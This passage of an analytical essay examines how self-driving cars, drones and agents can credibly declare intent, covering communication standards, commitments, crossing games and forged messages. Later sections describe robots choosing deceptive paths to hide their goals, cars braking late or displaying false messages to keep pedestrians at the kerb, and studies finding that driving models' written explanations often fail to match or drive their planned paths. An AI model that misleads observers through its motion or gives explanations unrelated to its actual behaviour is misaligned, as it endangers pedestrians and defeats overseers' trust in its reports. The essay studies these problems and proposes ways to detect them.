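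The protocols differ most in what they tell people. A pilot gets two words and an arc on a dial, but not the reason for the advisory or what the other aircraft has been advised to do. That is about as much as anyone can use in 35 seconds, but the Tupolev's crew might have decided differently if they had known that the 757 was descending. The controller had more time than either crew but received no information. Drone management could repeat this mistake. Unmanned Airspace asks whether service providers and the operators' flight coordinators will have the training and equipment to communicate with air traffic controllers.

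People under a drone's route would learn even less. Part 108 would require lights and a broadcast identity, which help someone find out whose drone it is but not where it is going. A passenger in car B would feel it slow with an empty road ahead, and a short message such as "letting a car in" would explain why. If B has a human driver, the message has to come before the car slows, or the driver may well accelerate and close the gap that the software has just committed to leaving.

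## When a declared intent can be believed

Before car A relies on car B's offer to open a gap on the motorway, it needs a reason to expect that B will do so. A pedestrian who sees "I am yielding" on the front of a car also needs a reason to believe it. The car might gain by misleading her, someone might have forged the message, or the software that writes the message might be largely separate from the software that controls the brakes. But first the message has to be definite enough to be true or false.

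### Messages defined by beliefs

FIPA (2002), a standard from the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, gives exact meanings to messages between software agents. It defines each type of message by what the sender believes and intends. For an "inform" message from agent i to agent j with content φ, the definition has two parts:

condition for sending: B<sub>i</sub>φ ∧ ¬B<sub>i</sub>(Bif<sub>j</sub>φ ∨ Uif<sub>j</sub>φ)

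intended effect: B<sub>j</sub>φ

B<sub>i</sub>φ means that i believes φ. Bif<sub>j</sub>φ means that j believes either φ or its opposite, and Uif<sub>j</sub>φ means that j leans one way without being sure. So i may send the message only if i believes φ and does not think that j already has a view on it. An "agree" message is an "inform" message in which i tells j that i intends to do something once a condition holds. Car B's offer to make room would be an "agree" message.

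If B has no such intention, it breaks the rule by agreeing, but A can't detect this. The standard simply describes senders as sincere. According to a footnote, an agent might not want to be sincere, for example to protect confidential information, but the standard does not cover such cases.

Wooldridge (1999) pointed out in *Verifying that Agents Implement a Communication Language* that nobody knew how to attribute beliefs and intentions of this kind to programs, so nobody could verify that a program followed the standard. Reading the code isn't enough to identify a program's beliefs, because the program could store a list called "beliefs" that never affects what it does.

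To solve this, Wooldridge replaced belief with a notion of knowledge that depends only on a program's internal state. A program knows φ if φ is true in every situation in which the program could be in its present state. For example, if a brake controller enters its "hold" state only when the car is stationary, then in that state it knows that the car is stationary. The proposed language also has a "commit" message, which guarantees an action before some condition becomes true, and a "refrain" message, which rules out an action until then. An inspector with the code could prove that a program uses these messages correctly. That might suit a regulator, but neither A nor a pedestrian has access to B's code.

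### Promises that a log can check

Singh (1999) argued in *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages* that defining messages by beliefs and intentions does not suit agents built in different ways, because there is no uniform way to determine what such agents believe or intend. The alternative is to define a message by the public obligation it creates. The winning bidder at an auction, for example, owes the price whether or not she meant to pay it.

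Chopra, Artikis and colleagues (2013), in *Research Directions in Agent Communication*, set out the views of nine researchers who disagreed about much else. They agreed that FIPA's definitions do not suit open systems and that commitments are an important tool for defining messages. In a commitment, one agent (the debtor) promises another (the creditor) to bring about a result if a condition is met:

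C(debtor, creditor, condition, result)

"I intend to yield" could become "if you step out while I am more than 30 metres away, I will stop before the line". The car is the debtor and the pedestrian is the creditor. A log of both their positions is enough to check the promise:

| What the log shows | Status of the promise |
|---|---|
| She steps out at 35 metres and the car stops before the line | Kept |
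| She steps out at 35 metres and the car crosses the line | Broken |
| She steps out at 20 metres | Never came into force |
| She stays at the kerb | Never came into force |

Drone traffic management already works much like this, since service providers compare each drone's position with the airspace its operator declared. Industrial plants are further behind. Markaj and colleagues leave comparing declared intentions with actual behaviour to future work.

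A commitment is easier to check than an intention partly because it conveys less. The car could keep its promise only because its engine failed just before the crosswalk, or break it despite braking as hard as it can. At 50 km/h, with a half-second delay before braking, it can stop within 30 metres on a dry road by slowing at about 4 metres per second squared. On ice it might need 70 metres, so it should promise less there. The promise also doesn't cover what happens at 29 metres, or whether the car will stay still until the pedestrian has reached the other side. She could work out both if she knew the car's goal was to let her cross.

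Messages can also cross in transit. Chopra and colleagues describe a customer who has reason to think a merchant owes a delivery while the merchant has reason to think otherwise. Similarly, a car might withdraw its promise just as the pedestrian steps out. One solution is to give each promise a fixed lifetime during which the car cannot withdraw it.

Frank Dignum, one of the nine researchers, raised the more basic objection that a commitment specifies what an agent owes, but not what it will do. Predicting its behaviour may require an institution that regulates how agents act on their commitments, and the agents have to know about it and accept it. For cars, that could mean a regulator that collects the logs and penalises breaches. Without enforcement, a pedestrian can rely only on the car's record.

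A record of kept promises has to be long to be useful. Suppose a pedestrian would step out only if the chance of a broken promise were below 1 in 1,000. To be 95% confident of that, someone would have to observe about 3,000 promises that came into force and see none broken. No pedestrian can collect that much evidence about one model of car, but a company with a large fleet could do it quickly. The count would have to start again whenever an update changed how the car brakes, and a record from dry streets would be little evidence of how the car behaves on icy ones.

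### When a free message is credible

A message can be credible even without an enforcer if the sender has no reason to lie. Economists call a message that costs nothing to send and binds nobody "cheap talk". In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed that how much a listener can learn from such a message depends on how closely the two sides' interests match.

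Suppose car A knows how urgently it needs to merge, on a scale from 0 to 1, and car B regards every value as equally likely. B wants to give A room equal to its true urgency, but A always wants 0.1 more. If B took exact figures literally, A would overstate its urgency by 0.1, so B can't rely on them. But A can send one of two credible messages, "not urgent" for anything below 0.3 and "urgent" for anything above. B responds to the first with 0.15 and to the second with 0.65, the averages of the two ranges. When A's urgency is exactly 0.3, it wants 0.4, equally far from both responses, so it gains nothing by switching messages.

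With this difference in interests, a finer set of messages would not be credible. A protocol that lets cars send their urgency to three decimal places is therefore no more informative than one with two levels, unless something else ensures that the cars report it truthfully. If A wanted 0.25 more room than B would like to give, B could learn nothing from a message that A can send without penalty.

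At the crosswalk, "I am yielding" is more credible than "I will not stop". Suppose the car prefers to go first but wants above all to avoid a collision. It would then rather the pedestrian stayed at the kerb, whether or not it could stop in time. It would display "I will not stop" in either case, so that message doesn't tell her whether it can stop. A car that could not stop would gain nothing from displaying "I am yielding", because she might step out and be hit. She can therefore believe that message, as long as the display works and nobody wants to hurt her.

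A car may have little reason to tell a pedestrian that it will yield, because doing so gives up its chance to go first. The exception is a car that has already decided to stop, perhaps because the law requires it. That car saves time if the pedestrian crosses at once, so both gain from an honest message.

Early braking is credible for a different reason. It delays the car, and a car that intended to go first would avoid that delay. It also shortens the distance needed to stop, so the pedestrian has less need to trust the car's intentions.

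### The crossing game

A pedestrian's decision also depends on how likely the car is to stop if she simply steps out. Suppose going first is worth 1 to her, waiting is worth 0, and a collision is worth −C. If the car fails to yield with probability q, and failing to yield means a collision, then stepping out is worth

(1 − q) × 1 − q × C

This is above 0 when q is less than 1/(1 + C). If a collision is a thousand times as bad as going first is good, she should step out when the chance that the car fails to yield is below 1 in 1,001. A serious injury would be far more than a thousand times as bad as a few seconds' wait, so a realistic threshold is much lower. But the threshold is always above zero, so she should go first if the car is certain to yield.

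People estimate q from experience. Scientific American's *How Pedestrians Will Defeat Autonomous Vehicles* notes that residents of a city cross more easily than tourists because they know how local drivers behave. If driverless cars always yielded, everyone could learn this quickly. *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) analyses the resulting game. According to UC Santa Cruz, Millard-Ball's university, the model suggests that pedestrians could act with impunity because these cars avoid risk by design. City centres might then become better places to walk, but slow journeys might discourage people from using the cars.

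The prediction depends on pedestrians being able to tell which cars drive themselves. As The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars Into Traffic Jam Hell* explains, people who can't tell may wait to make sure a car has noticed them. The marker lamps that regulators are now discussing would remove that uncertainty. The prediction also depends on speed, because stepping out within a car's stopping distance is dangerous even if the car is designed to yield. Pedestrians could therefore take advantage most easily on slow streets, where that distance is short.

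Fox, Camara and colleagues (2018), in *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?*, modelled the approach as a series of turns in which the car and the pedestrian can each advance or slow down. If position is the only signal, the best strategies for both include a small chance of a collision. This is because, by the simple formula, the pedestrian waits only if the car fails to yield with a probability of at least 1/(1 + C). If she is sure it will yield, she never waits.

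No manufacturer could defend a policy of occasionally hitting people. The car would have to use a milder deterrent much more often, such as stopping in a pedestrian's path so that she has to walk round it. If she dislikes this only as much as she likes going first, C is 1, and the car would have to block her at least half the time.

### What people and cars do on the street

Surveys suggest that people expect driverless cars to be easy to exploit. *Wait or cross?* (2026), a paper on how pedestrians respond to automated trucks, summarises an Australian survey of 493 people by Zhao and colleagues. Respondents reported a significantly higher intention to make risky crossings in front of automated vehicles than in front of human drivers, and they thought the risk was lower with automated vehicles.

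Intentions stated in a questionnaire are weak evidence of behaviour. *Human-Centered Design for Connected Automation* (2025) describes research by Jayaraman and colleagues in which pedestrians expected fully automated vehicles always to stop for them. But when the researchers observed real-world behaviour, they found no discernible difference between how people interacted with these vehicles and with human-driven ones. At least anecdotally, though, some drivers do take advantage of automated vehicles. InsideEVs' *Austin Woman Says She Regularly Cuts Off Waymos. It’s Not Just Her* reports on a driver who goes first at stop signs, even out of turn, because she knows a Waymo robotaxi will wait.

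However, Waymo's cars do not always yield. In one week, the columnist Geoffrey Fowler filmed more than a dozen failing to stop for him at a marked crosswalk in San Francisco, according to Planetizen's *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians*. This is one person's experience at one crossing, and it doesn't show how often the cars did stop. According to Slashdot's *Should Waymo Robotaxis Always Stop for Pedestrians in Crosswalks?*, Waymo replied that its cars consider "signals of pedestrian intent", including forward motion. The company added that a car might not stop if vehicles beside it were not yielding.

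In one video, Fowler takes a single step off the kerb and pauses to see whether the car will stop. This is a sensible way to test the car's intent, but software that looks for forward motion treats the pause as evidence that he isn't crossing. Each side is waiting for the other to show its intent first. Fowler objected that California law requires cars to stop for pedestrians in a crosswalk, whatever the software predicts. Such a legal duty works like a public commitment because it depends on where the pedestrian is, not on the car's estimate of what she intends.

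The cars also seem to have become more assertive. *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) describes robotaxis that used to wait politely at stop signs but now bend traffic laws and act impatiently toward pedestrians. The crossing game would predict this change from a company whose cars were losing time by always giving way, but that doesn't show that pedestrians caused it.

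### Hidden goals and well-meant deception

The methods that make a robot's motion legible can also make it misleading. A planner with a model of the observer can choose a path that makes the true goal look less likely. In the earlier example, a robot starts at (0, 0) and heads for the goal at (1, 4), not the one at (−1, 4). If it first moves to (−0.5, 2), the observer model gives the true goal a probability of 0.39 at that point, compared with 0.61 on the direct path. The deceptive path is only 11% longer than the direct one.

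Deception through movement therefore takes little extra travel when the goals are close together and the robot is still far from both. It takes more near the end, because the robot has to undo its detour. An observer who suspects deception should give less weight to early movements and avoid acting on them in ways she can't reverse. She can also ask for a commitment, such as a promise not to enter a certain area, because a detour can't disguise a breach of it.

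A car that brakes late can mislead pedestrians into thinking it won't stop, because until it brakes it moves exactly like a car that won't. This may be harmless if the designers only wanted to save time, but it is deception if they chose late braking because it keeps people at the kerb. An investigator could look for this motive by changing the scenario, for example by adding a barrier in simulation that keeps the pedestrian back and checking whether the car still brakes late.

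Some deception is meant to help. A car that is about to stop might display "not stopping" because its sensors have detected a motorcycle in the next lane and the designers want a pedestrian to stay where she is. This might work the first few times. But if the car often stops after displaying the message, people will learn to ignore it, even when it is true. An honest warning, such as "motorcycle passing", would protect her without teaching people to ignore the display, if she had time to read it. Deception is also more dangerous when people trust the display than when they check it against the car's movement.

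The European Union's AI Act prohibits AI systems that use deceptive techniques to materially distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm, but it exempts research before a product reaches the market. A display that misled people for their own safety might fall outside the ban until it hurt someone. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* proposes four levels of safeguards for the exempt research, modelled on those for laboratories that handle dangerous microbes. Each project is assigned the level of its worst score on five dimensions, including severity, reversibility and the number of people affected. At the third level and above, researchers would have to develop ways to detect and counter a deceptive technique while developing the technique. A study of bluffing cars on public streets would probably reach that level, because the possible harm is severe and irreversible.

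### Forged messages

An attacker may also send a message in another machine's name. Aircraft broadcast their positions by ADS-B without a cryptographic signature, so a receiver can't tell from the message alone whether a real aircraft sent it. The security standards for messages between road vehicles provide for signatures. A valid signature shows that the sender holds an approved certificate and that nobody has changed the message, but a car with a faulty sensor or compromised software can still sign a false position.

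Receivers therefore need further evidence. A car can check another vehicle's claimed position against its own radar and cameras, and reject claims of movements that no vehicle could make. Ground stations can calculate where an aircraft's broadcast came from by comparing when it reached each of them. Timestamps let receivers reject recordings of old messages, and the authority that issued a certificate can withdraw it after misuse. Signatures also make it hard for a car's operator to deny a promise that the car has signed.

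The evidence a machine needs also depends on the harm a false message could do. A car that slows for a forged warning loses a few seconds, but one that speeds up for a forged offer to yield could crash. It therefore makes sense to require stronger evidence before becoming less careful than before becoming more careful. However, attackers could exploit the weaker standard for warnings. Under the proposed Part 108, drones would have to give way to any crewed aircraft that broadcasts its position, so a stream of forged positions could keep them out of an area altogether. Even warnings need cross-checks, although a drone may have to move aside first and check afterwards.

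### Whether a car's explanation matches its path

Some driving software now writes out reasons for its actions. A vision-language-action model takes in camera images and produces a planned path and text such as "slowing for the pedestrian". The text looks like a declaration of intent, but the path might not match it, or might match without depending on it.

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested four such models. They first took scenes in which a model's text mentioned moving left or right, and checked on which side the path ended. On one set of scenes, AutoVLA's path matched its text in 187 of 202 cases. Alpamayo-1.5 matched in only 71 of 155 and its predecessor Alpamayo-R1 in 59 of 121, no better than a coin toss. (The fourth model, ORION, mentioned a direction too rarely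 to judge.)

The test may be unfair to the Alpamayo models because their text often describes a small nudge within the lane, and a car that nudges left in a lane that curves right can still end up on the right. Still, a passenger who read "nudge left" would have learned almost nothing about where the car would go.

The team then changed the text and had the model plan its path again from the same images. In one edit they deleted the text, and in another a language model rewrote the decision, for example turning "nudge left" into "nudge right". The table gives the average distance in metres between the old and new paths. The first two columns leave out the change caused by harmless rewording.

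| Model | Text deleted | Decision rewritten | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.67 | 0.26 | 2.58 |
| ORION | 0.18 | −0.02 | 2.41 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | Under 0.01 | 0.64 | 3.28 |

(ORION's figures come from a different set of scenes.) Rewriting the decision had at most a fifth of the effect of blanking the cameras. Removing the text affected AutoVLA and ORION more than changing its meaning did. The meaning of AutoVLA's text is therefore not the main reason its path usually agrees with that text. AutoVLA also receives a driving instruction, which may shape both the text and the path. Alpamayo-1.5 depends more on its text, but its path often contradicts it.

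A car can ignore a false sentence and still drive well. If the cameras show a truck on the left and someone has changed the text to put it on the right, a safe car should rely on its cameras. But the result weakens the text as an explanation, because the car would have done much the same thing if it had given a different reason.

In a third test, Manalu and colleagues used image editing to remove the object given as the reason in a model's text, such as a stopped truck. The new text no longer mentioned the object, which is encouraging, but the path did not always follow the new text. In one case, Alpamayo-1.5's text changed from nudging right around a truck to nudging left because of another vehicle, but its path stayed about the same. The paper does not report how often this happened.

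In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) tested whether models that understand the causes in a traffic scene also plan better paths. They gave 13 models 7,285 questions, such as whether the car would still have proceeded if the light had been red. The best model answered 70.6% correctly, compared with 45.8% for guessing. Across the models, the correlation between correct answers and errors in the planned path was −0.1. With only 13 models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.5, so this is weak evidence that the two abilities are unrelated.

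Chembu and colleagues also replaced the models' reasoning with contradictory reasons in a single scene, and Alpamayo-1.5's path did not change. This seems to conflict with the 0.64 metres in the table, which is the better guide because it is an average over hundreds of scenes.

Rewarding models in training when their reasoning leads to a good path is an obvious remedy that may backfire. Chembu and colleagues compared four driving models with the general-purpose models that shared their language software. All four driving models scored lower on the causal questions, by 2 to 34 percentage points. Losses were largest with rewards that tied reasoning to familiar driving paths and smallest with rewards that graded answers separately from actions. Four comparisons are too few to settle how to train such models.

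A simpler safeguard is to compare the text with the planned path before showing it. If the text describes moving left and the path goes right, the car could withhold the explanation. This would catch mismatches in direction but not a false reason for a correct action, such as "slowing for the pedestrian" when the car is slowing for the queue beyond her. To find false reasons, developers would have to remove the pedestrian from the images and see whether the car still slows.
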